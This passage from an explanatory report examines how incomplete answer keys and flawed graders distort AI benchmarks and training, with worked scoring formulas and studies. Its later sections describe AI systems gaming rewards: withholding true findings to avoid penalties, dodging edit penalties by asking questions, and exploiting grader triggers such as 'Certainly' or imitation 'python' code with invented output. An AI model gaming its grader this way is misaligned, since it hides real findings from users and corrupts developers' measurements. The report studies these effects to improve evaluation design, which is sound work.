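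The likely reason is that the researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same instructions but often judged by that criterion anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 percentage points better on these pairs. So for these pairs, the benchmark partly measures whether a model applies the researchers' criterion, which is different from recognizing good research.

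Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of the disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. If the researcher who supplies the label doesn't know the earlier work, a model that does can make the better choice and be marked wrong. Discussion should catch some of these mistakes, but it won't help when neither researcher knows the work.

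The researchers also worked fast. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The reader also thought the models had too little information, since they couldn't search the web.

### Errors planted in papers

A benchmark builder who inserts an error into a paper knows what is wrong and where. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 types that ranged from faulty statistics to unjustified claims about causes. The first set was far too easy for current models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting information that a careful reader would need, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

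Eleven systems then reviewed the papers. The table gives four of them.

| System | Planted errors caught | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. Any correct findings beyond those errors would be among the comments that matched none of them, and GPT-5.5 made roughly 440 such comments at its high reasoning setting. The original papers also had flaws, but nobody checked which of the extra comments were right. Systems that caught more planted errors tended to make more comments, which could mean that they are better at detecting errors or just less selective. The two versions of GPT-5.5 are an exception, since the one without reasoning made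 192 more comments but caught five fewer errors.

Litvak doesn't report a catch rate for each type of error, but omissions were clearly the hardest to catch. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't tell whether the researchers left out unfavorable results. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, was among the best at finding flaws in study design, statistics and internal consistency, but among the weakest on causal inference, incomplete reporting and overgeneralization.

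*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in a more controlled test on medical notes. A language model compared two versions of a note, one with a planted error. Across eight judge setups, it scored the flawed version lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. In another study that the paper cites, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems particular to the models. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive version of this method still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6% of the complete ones.

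Omissions are also hard to plant. Almost a third of the facts in the medical notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors but didn't verify all 100 by hand, so some of the deleted information may survive elsewhere in the papers. If a system found it there and correctly reported no omission, the benchmark would still count a miss.

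A catch rate for planted errors doesn't carry over directly to natural ones, because Litvak spread the errors evenly across types and nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Litvak suggests using the catch rate for each type to estimate this. If systems catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, real papers probably contain about ten times as many errors of that type as the systems find. The method fails for any type that no system catches, and it assumes that the errors the systems report in real papers are genuine.

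### Clinicians' notes and the conversations behind them

In some fields, researchers can check the answer key against an independent record. For AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, the answer key is a clinician's note and the record is the transcript. The 98 clinicians' notes mentioned earlier, all of which differed from their transcripts, came from two public collections that researchers use to score these drafts. In one collection, the audit found 1,030 discrepancies in 53 notes and classed 345 of them as critical.

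Missing facts made up 56% of the 1,030. If an AI scribe recorded one of them, the key would contain nothing to match it, so the correct statement could count as an invention. Most of the rest were plain errors or guesses stated as facts. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion," and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

The audit applied a strict standard: whether the note preserved the facts established in the conversation. Good clinicians deliberately leave some of these out to keep notes short. It is also hard to say how many of the omissions matter. Two language models that graded the importance of the same details without a written standard agreed only slightly (kappa 0.18). Agreement was higher (kappa 0.66) for another pair of models given a detailed rubric.

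The researchers built a replacement key from the transcripts. They tested the method on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed, but its lists were longer than theirs. With a key like this, a scribe can earn credit for facts the clinician left out, but a sensibly brief scribe may lose points.

### A second panel for the same X-rays

An X-ray comes with no record of the correct findings. Researchers who doubt its labels can ask other experts, but their labels are also only opinions.

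In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with help from an AI classifier that was right about 70% of the images. The labels came from a public repository that grades arthritis from 0 to 4, where 0 means none, 1 means doubtful and 2 or higher means present. The researchers excluded images graded 1.

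A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images without seeing the original labels. They put 23 of the 50 in grade 1. The main analysis excluded these and scored the students on the other 27.

| Labels | Images | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 4.9 points |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 2.4 points |

The gain was statistically significant with the repository's labels but not with the panel's. Most of the reduction in the gain came from dropping the 23 doubtful images, so it is not clear evidence that bad labels exaggerated the benefit of AI. Baltay and colleagues also compared the students' answers just before and just after they saw the classifier's. With the repository's labels, seeing the classifier's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the doubtful images and by 2.5 points on the other 27.

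The classifier was trained on the same repository's labels. On ambiguous images, it steered students toward those labels, which counted as an improvement under the answer key. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images, the benefit almost disappeared if they counted the doubtful ones as healthy, and was small and not significant if they counted them as arthritis.

These results don't establish that the new labels are better. The panel's members agreed only slightly on the exact grade before discussing the images (kappa 0.18), and they graded more severely on average than the repository did. As with the medical exam questions where "yes" and "maybe" were both defensible, the answer key requires a choice that the evidence may not support. A system that correctly called all 23 images uncertain would be marked wrong on every one under the repository's labels.

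Changing the labels also changed the apparent relationship between students' personalities and their accuracy. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the repository's labels, but slightly more accurate, though not significantly so, when the same decisions were scored against the panel's labels.

### Evidence that arrives after the prediction

Later experiments can settle some questions that experts can't. CAFA, a long-running challenge for programs that predict what proteins do, relies on this. Teams submit their predictions before a deadline, and laboratories go on publishing experiments. The organizers later score the predictions against the functions those experiments have confirmed.

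Suppose a protein has three functions, but the answer key lists only the one that experiments have confirmed so far. A program that correctly predicts that function and one of the others has a measured precision of 50%. If a laboratory confirms the second predicted function a year later and the key is updated, the same two predictions will score 100%. Researchers call this an open-world problem, because a missing record of a function isn't evidence that the protein lacks it. Laboratories also tend to test the functions they already suspect, so the key probably favors programs that make conventional predictions.

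*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies a similar method to research ideas. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, using only literature from before a cutoff in 2025. The benchmark compares the proposals with papers researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the specific approaches that the researchers later pursued.

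To test whether proposals that match no paper are good ideas that everyone else overlooked, experts rated proposals without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the lowest ratings on average, which is evidence against giving unmatched ideas much credit by default. But a low average doesn't rule out a few excellent proposals, and the experts may share their field's reluctance to take unfamiliar ideas seriously.

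Benchmark builders can avoid waiting for results by using experiments that are finished but unpublished. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, which uses 21 such results from seven academics. A model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The correct answer depends on the result of a single experiment rather than anyone's taste in research, so a model that rightly doubted the hypothesis would lose points if the result was a fluke. The test also has too few results to distinguish models unless they differ greatly.

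Anthropic's BioMysteryBench takes its answers from how the data were produced. For example, if a laboratory switches off one gene in a group of cells and measures the effects, a benchmark can ask which gene it was. The laboratory knows the answer even if no expert could work it out from the measurements. But the answer key contains only that one fact, so a system that reported signs of bacterial contamination in the same data would get no credit for it, however useful the warning was.

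EUREKA-Bench, another OpenAI test that Turner describes, handles unexpected work better. A model develops a new method for a task such as predicting protein stability, and its score depends on how accurately the method predicts results the model hasn't seen. Nobody compares the method with a reference solution, so an unfamiliar approach can earn full marks for accuracy. A separate grade covers novelty.

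### What each key can credit and how long it takes

Expert labels take a lot of time even when each judgment is quick. For TASTE, four researchers spent two and a half hours on each group of 15 proposals. That came to about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly an hour for each of the benchmark's 92 comparisons. CoCoReviewBench was far cheaper, at about $1,000 for 3,900 papers, because reviewers had already reviewed the papers for conferences.

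| Source of the key | Correct findings it can credit | Correct findings it misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Those the experts also made | Points that no expert raised, or that most experts reject | Hours to weeks of expert work, unless the opinions already exist |
| Planted errors | The planted errors | Natural errors in the same material | Little, apart from checking that each error is real |
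| A second panel or an independent record | Those missing from the first key but present in the second | Those missing from both | Another round of labeling |
| Later evidence | Predictions that someone has since confirmed | True predictions that nobody has tested | Months or years |
| Facts fixed by the experiment | The recorded fact | Anything else that is true of the data | Little, once someone has run the experiment |

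Some of these methods work well together, such as using planted errors to roughly estimate recall and a random sample of the unmatched comments to estimate precision. Checking 100 of GPT-5.5's roughly 440 extra comments, at ten minutes each, would take one psychologist about 17 hours. If psychologists disagreed about the comments as often as the safety researchers disagreed about proposals, several would have to judge each comment, and even their majority verdict would be weak evidence that the comment was right or wrong.

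## When penalties for unlisted findings make it rational to report less

Benchmark builders who lack the resources to review unlisted findings may deduct points for each one. A system can then raise its score by leaving out true findings that the reference answers probably lack, and developers who train or choose systems by that score encourage these omissions.

### The reporting threshold

Suppose a system has a possible finding and can either report it or leave it out. The finding is true with probability q. If it is true, the key contains it with probability c, which is the coverage of the key applied to a single finding. A report that matches the key earns 1 point, a report that matches nothing costs L points, and leaving the finding out scores 0. If every entry in the key is correct, only true findings can match, so the chance of a match is q × c. The expected score for reporting is

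qc − L × (1 − qc)

which is above zero only if

q > L / ((1 + L) × c)

When the penalty for an unlisted finding equals the reward for a listed one (L = 1) and the key is complete, a finding is worth reporting if it is more likely true than false. If the key contains only 60% of true findings (c = 0.6), a finding has to be at least 83% likely to be true. At c = 0.5, reporting a finding that is certain to be true only breaks even on average, and at lower values of c it loses points.

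| Cost of an unmatched report, L | Threshold for q when c = 1 | When c = 0.8 | When c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | Never worth reporting |
| 9 | 0.90 | Never worth reporting | Never worth reporting |

F1 implicitly includes a similar penalty. It equals twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the number of reports and the number of entries in the key. One more report therefore raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. System A in the earlier example had an F1 of 0.53, so another report would need a 27% chance of matching. A system with an F1 of 0.90 would need 45%. For the same key and number of reports, a system with a higher F1 also loses more if it reports a finding that the key lacks.

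A system can learn to report less without knowing c or doing this calculation, because training with such a score makes any behavior that loses points less common. A model that was neither trained on the score nor told about it has no such incentive, but its developers can introduce the same bias by choosing the version or prompt that scores best.

### Unusual findings that are true

Answer keys cover some types of finding more fully than others, because the people who write them tend to look for familiar problems. Suppose a system reviewing a program could report 20 findings, ten of a common type and ten of an unusual type, and L is 1.

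| | Common type | Unusual type |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the finding is true, q | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the key contains it if true, c | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a match | 0.54 | 0.285 |
| Expected score for reporting it | +0.08 | −0.43 |

The system scores best by reporting all ten common findings and none of the unusual ones. On average, four of the ten it reports are false, and nine or ten of those it withholds are true. Its true precision would be 78% if it reported everything, but is 60% when it maximizes its score. The penalty, which was meant to discourage false alarms, here increases their share of the report.

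Lowering the penalty doesn't solve this, because no single value of L gives the right threshold for both common and unusual findings. A builder who estimates c at 0.6 overall, and wants systems to report anything more likely true than false, would set L to 0.43. Common findings would then be worth reporting if they were more than 33% likely to be true, so systems would report many false ones. Unusual findings would still only break even if they were certain to be true.

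### When extra guesses are free

If L is 0, the threshold is 0 for any finding the key could contain. Recall-only tests such as EVMbench work this way, so a system can only gain by adding another guess. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI's 2024 paper on training a model to criticize code, reports this effect in human ratings, where a model can typically raise its ratings for thoroughness, and for catching a particular bug, by writing long critiques that cover many points.

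Some security tests deliberately come close to this. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for programs that scan code, recommends the F3 score, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, on the grounds that a missed vulnerability does far more harm than a false alarm. A scanner with 90% recall and 30% precision gets an F3 of 0.75, while one with 40% recall and 90% precision gets 0.42. Their F1 scores are 0.45 and 0.55, which reverses the order. By the same reasoning as for F1, another report raises F3 if its chance of matching exceeds a tenth of the current score. The first scanner would therefore gain from any guess with more than a 7.5% chance of matching.

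The same incentive exists on questions with a single answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they give an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

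Scoring models only on accuracy can discourage developers from making them more cautious. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer.

They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of L, answering is worthwhile above a confidence of L/(1 + L), which is the reporting threshold with c = 1. This is reasonable when the key holds the one right answer, but on an open list the same penalty would also discourage reporting true findings. A penalty of 3 is meant to stop answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. If the key covered less than 75% of the true findings of each type, that penalty would make reporting any finding lower the expected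 score.

### Systems that stop early

AI systems sometimes report only part of what is there. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert one, three, five or nine security flaws into source files from GitHub. The five models under study then tried to name the types of flaw in each file from a list of 25. The table gives recall for two of the models.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B, one flaw | Llama 3.3 70B, nine flaws | GPT-4o mini, one flaw | GPT-4o mini, nine flaws |
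|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94% | 46% | 90% | 30% |
| C++ | 82% | 45% | 80% | 24% |
| JavaScript | 93% | 43% | 95% | 27% |
| Python | 51% | 59% | 55% | 50% |

Precision was close to 100% in almost every test. A high reporting threshold would produce this pattern of few false alarms and many omissions, and Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as "giving up" after a few findings. But the prompt asked for all vulnerabilities and mentioned no penalty, and the study didn't examine how the models had been rewarded in training.

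Several other explanations are possible. The models may have had trouble with long files containing many flaws. The model used to insert the flaws may not always have inserted all nine, and the paper describes no check that it did. A general tendency to stop early should also have lowered Llama's recall in Python, where it rose instead. The results also appear to contain at least one copying error, since the figures for another model, Mistral Small, are identical in Python and C to four decimal places.

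The study's answer key was incomplete because it treated the original GitHub files as free of flaws. Pushkar and colleagues acknowledge that a correct report of a flaw already in those files would count as false. But precision was near 100%, so the models must have made very few such reports. Either the original files had few flaws of the 25 types, or the models missed or withheld them.

OpenAI's remark that agents on EVMbench sometimes stop after a single issue is also weak evidence about penalties, because under recall scoring stopping early can only lower an agent's score. Agents did best in a different part of the test, where they had to keep attacking a contract until they had drained its funds. They may stop early when looking for issues because that task has no clear finishing point, although habits from training could also contribute.

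### Experiments with different penalties

Training experiments give much stronger evidence that penalties make models hold back. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles. Each copy earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer, and only the size of the penalty was meant to differ. (The copy with no penalty also needed slightly different training settings.)

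With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything. A larger model trained on competition math showed a similar but weaker pattern. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstention from almost nothing to 34%.

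Training can make a model abstain more than its scoring rule justifies, as happened with the model trained with a penalty of 20. Always abstaining scores 0, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues rescored it with a penalty of 20.

A gap in the key raises the threshold for reporting, just as a larger penalty does. With c = 0.6 and L = 1, the threshold is the same as with a complete key and a penalty of 5. With c just above 0.52, it is the same as with a complete key and a penalty of 20. This isn't enough to predict the same collapse, because rewards would vary differently during training, but a modest penalty may discourage reporting more than its size suggests when the key has large gaps.

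Penalties stated in a prompt have much weaker effects. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even at the highest penalty. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four would still have scored higher by never answering.

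The wording of a prompt often affects abstention more than the confidence threshold it sets. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the models barely took the threshold into account.

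Other prompt experiments had similar results. In *I-CALM* (2026), the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong stayed at 42–43% when the announced penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, but fell to 28.5% when the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and varied the penalty between 0.5 and 2 points. According to Moon's summary, telling models to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. The reporting threshold is therefore more useful for predicting what a model may learn in training than how it will respond to a prompt that describes the scoring.

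### Evidence from code tools

Developers of coding tools sometimes deliberately set a threshold for showing suggestions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its autocomplete model with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion is then worth showing if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Because Cursor compared two different models, the penalty may not explain the whole change.

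A model can avoid a penalty in a way its developers didn't intend. According to AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), Cursor penalized the model Composer for unwanted edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions on risky tasks, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, and it began editing much less often.

Models trained to detect vulnerabilities can learn to under-report even when false alarms carry no explicit penalty. *VULPO* (2025) varied the extra reward for correctly identifying vulnerable code. The model favored the easier verdict that code was safe when this reward was too small, and its overall performance suffered when the reward was too large. *From SFT to RL* (2026) describes a similar imbalance when the reward depends on naming the right type of flaw, which is much harder than predicting that code is safe. A model rewarded only for a correct verdict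 of "vulnerable" or "safe" also performed worse than it had before that stage of training. According to the paper, such rewards often fail because models learn to guess labels without correct reasoning.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a model to judge code, comparing penalties of 0 and 0.5 for accepting a faulty program. This penalty discourages missed faults, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of a larger penalty for false alarms.

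OpenAI's code reviewer is designed to withhold some findings. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) accept somewhat lower recall because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false one wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the bug is in the reference answers, because finding a real bug helps the programmer either way.

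The reviewer also shifts from high precision toward high recall as its guidelines move from asking for only the most critical problems to asking for as many findings as possible. But Trębacz and colleagues measured how more computing time changed its recall of issues people had already identified, and they acknowledge that this test can't show whether any new findings are correct.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an incomplete answer key. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty but used puzzles with known answers, and Cursor relied on users' reactions instead of a list of answers. The experiments make it plausible that penalizing unlisted findings would teach a model to withhold them, but they don't measure how strong that effect would be.

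A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on programs with the same planted flaws and the same penalty for unmatched reports. The answer key would list every flaw for one copy and omit all flaws of one type for the other. Researchers could then check whether the second copy stopped reporting that type in new programs. They would also need to ask it about individual flaws of that type to find out whether it could still recognize them.

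### Remedies and their costs

Benchmark builders could withhold the penalty for an unlisted finding until someone has reviewed it. If reviewers examine every finding and judge it correctly, true findings earn a point whether or not the key lists them. The threshold then returns to L/(1 + L) and no longer depends on c.

If reviewers examine only some findings, guessing becomes worthwhile again. With L = 1, c = 0.6 and a random tenth of the unlisted findings under review, reporting any finding more than about 14% likely to be true raises the expected score. A system could also lower its risk by submitting more reports than the reviewers can handle. To prevent this, the scorer can multiply the result of each review by ten, so that a true finding earns 10 points and a false one loses 10. On average, this gives the same incentive as reviewing everything. However, scores then depend more on which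 findings are selected for review, and any mistake the reviewers make also counts ten times. That is tolerable across thousands of findings but would make the reward for a single short report very noisy.

Another option is to have systems state the probability that each finding matches, and to score it with a proper scoring rule, which gives a system its best expected score when it states the probability it actually assigns. For example, a stated probability p could earn 2p − p² if the finding matches and −p² if it doesn't. If the real chance of a match is m, the expected score is highest at p = m, where it equals m². Since m² is never negative, leaving a finding out wouldn't improve a system's expected score.

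But with an incomplete key, the rule scores a stated probability by whether the finding matches the key, which can differ from whether it is true. For the unusual findings in the earlier example, the best number to state is 28.5%, although each is 95% likely to be true, so a user would see a nearly certain finding labeled as doubtful. The rule gives useful probabilities only if reviewers decide which findings are true. It also encourages very long reports, because even a guess with a 1% chance of matching adds slightly to the score.

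Models' probabilities may also need correction. Moon asked models how likely their answers were to be true, adjusted the numbers using questions with known answers, and had a program withhold any answer below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this scored better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon applied an adjustment from one set of questions to a harder set at a 75% threshold, the method did worse than never answering. On an open list, an adjustment based on an incomplete key would also lower the probabilities of unusual true findings.

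*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) takes a related approach, training models to state their confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model of this kind with their own models, which were trained with penalties, on competition math. They did equally well when errors weren't penalized, but the models trained with penalties scored higher when errors were.

Benchmark builders can also publish separate scores for listed and unlisted findings. For systems A and B in the earlier example, these would show that B did better on both, which F1 hid. Someone still has to review the unlisted reports, and if each system leads on one score, readers have to decide which score matters more. Developers also still have to decide what to reward in training, where they usually have to combine the scores into one number.

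A limit on the number of reports stops a system from gaining by endless guessing without penalizing unlisted findings, but the system still has reason to favor familiar ones. With a limit of ten and no penalty, the system with 20 possible findings would again submit the ten common ones, because they are more likely to match the reference answers. A limit can also force a system to omit real flaws in a program that has many.

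Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* includes sample instructions that limit only a code reviewer's minor comments. The reviewer lists at most five and gives the number of the rest. The limit doesn't affect serious findings as long as the reviewer classifies them correctly. The programmer can't check the unlisted minor comments without asking for the full list.

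## When training on a flawed key teaches agreement with it

A model penalized during training for reporting findings that are missing from the answer key can learn to withhold them. If there are consistent errors in the key or the grading, the model can also learn to make the same errors.

In reinforcement learning from an automatic grader, a model writes several answers to one problem, and the grader gives each a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers like those that scored above the group's average more likely, and answers like those that scored below it less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

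### Random errors and regular ones

The earlier formula for a grader's false rejection rate (r) and false acceptance rate (f) also gives the average reward in training. If neither rate depends on what the answers contain, a model that answers correctly with probability a receives an average reward of f + (1 − r − f) × a. As long as r + f is below 1, a model that is right more often receives more reward. Even the lenient language-model grader described earlier gives an average reward of 0.84 for a correct answer and 0.34 for a wrong one.

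Suppose the errors follow a habit of the people who wrote the key. One question in 20 asks how many days an event lasts, and the writers always forget to count the last day. A model that counts correctly scores 0.95 on average, while a model that has learned to leave out the last day scores 1, so training rewards the mistake. If a typist had instead entered random wrong numbers for one question in 20, the key would have the same 5% error rate, but no habit would reproduce its errors. Counting correctly would remain the best policy unless the model memorized the individual entries.

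Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do over a whole training run. Let p be the share of wrong answers that a model gives to a problem, and let J stand for 1 − r − f. In a simplified version of a common training algorithm,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J settles the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A model that never answers a problem correctly (p = 1) can't start learning it even from a perfect grader.

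In this theory, random errors only slow the model's learning. But real training runs end, so a model that learns more slowly finishes with a lower score. In the same study's coding experiments, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with a clean grader. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Since these scores differ at the same J, J doesn't capture all the harm, even for random errors.

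### False rejections in math training

The *TinyV* study, whose audit of rejected math answers appeared earlier, also measured how such rejections affect training. It trained two Qwen models with a rule-based grader, sampling eight answers to each problem. At a typical step, about 20% of the answers were correct but rejected by the grader. Early in training, the grader found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while language models checking the same answers found none for 35%. The model could learn nothing from the other 15% of problems, although it had solved each of them at least once.

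*TinyV* addresses this with a small language model that rechecks only the answers the grading rules reject. The table compares training with and without the recheck.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with recheck | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
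| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of problems the researchers chose because rules have difficulty checking the answers. They also trained on problems that had already produced false rejections, so the effect on an ordinary training set would probably be smaller. Gupta and Joshi describe two other attempts to improve on rule-based rewards, which added 0.8 and 2.3 points.

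### Errors a model can learn to exploit

A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer and may teach the model to produce more wrong answers, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always calculate the right answer. With an accurate grader, their two small models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then built various errors into the grader.

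| Error built into the grader | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Random false rejections or acceptances | Learned more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | Stopped using the mark, then caught up |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Evaded the rule, then improved after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stopped improving too early |
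| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

The English rule rejected nearly every correct answer at first, but it did less lasting damage than the word "python". One model got around the rule by switching to Chinese, and the other fooled the language detector by repeating English words.

The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behavior. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning and, according to Gupta and Joshi, still reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. A model rewarded for "python" began writing imitation code and inventing its output, and ended at 0.6%.

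The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the grader accepted by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. The grader then made fewer mistakes, but they were all in the same direction, and the models did worse.

Something similar happens with real graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge that favored opening phrases. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

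Software tests that let some faulty programs pass seem less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not increase the share of faulty programs that passed in any of the three model families it tried. Gupta and Joshi report that the undeserved rewards raised the training score by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The bugs that the tests miss probably differ from one problem to the next, so there is no single trick for a model to learn.

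Occasional access to an accurate grader helps. In the arithmetic experiments, using one at every tenth step largely restored learning in runs that would otherwise have stalled. Preventing the "python" collapse required using one at every second step. In most cases, the model still produced the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning.

### Why the studies of noisy rewards disagree

In some experiments, large amounts of noise did little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With 20% of the groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the score with clean rewards. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible.

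The design explains much of this tolerance. Reversing the results for a whole group exactly reverses its training signal. If that happens to 20% of groups, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength (80% minus 20%). The researchers also drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, whereas a false entry in a key would mislead the model on that problem every time. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't model such persistent blind spots. When they reversed the results for individual answers instead of those for whole groups, a rate of only 10% lowered the best scores by about three to five points, although most of those figures come from one or two runs.

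In another study, covered by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model scored 72% on a math test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory of random errors doesn't predict.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged a report that a model had improved greatly after training on only wrong answers. They checked 20 of those answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the grader missed an equivalent form. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers. The incomplete key had led researchers to underestimate the harm that wrong keys do.

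Training on the remaining answers, which really were wrong, left the model 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than training on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Even a key with 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The wrong answers were mistakes a model typically makes, so they were easy to reproduce, and the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one. Training on the wrong key also made the model less likely to find a right answer in several attempts than it was before training.

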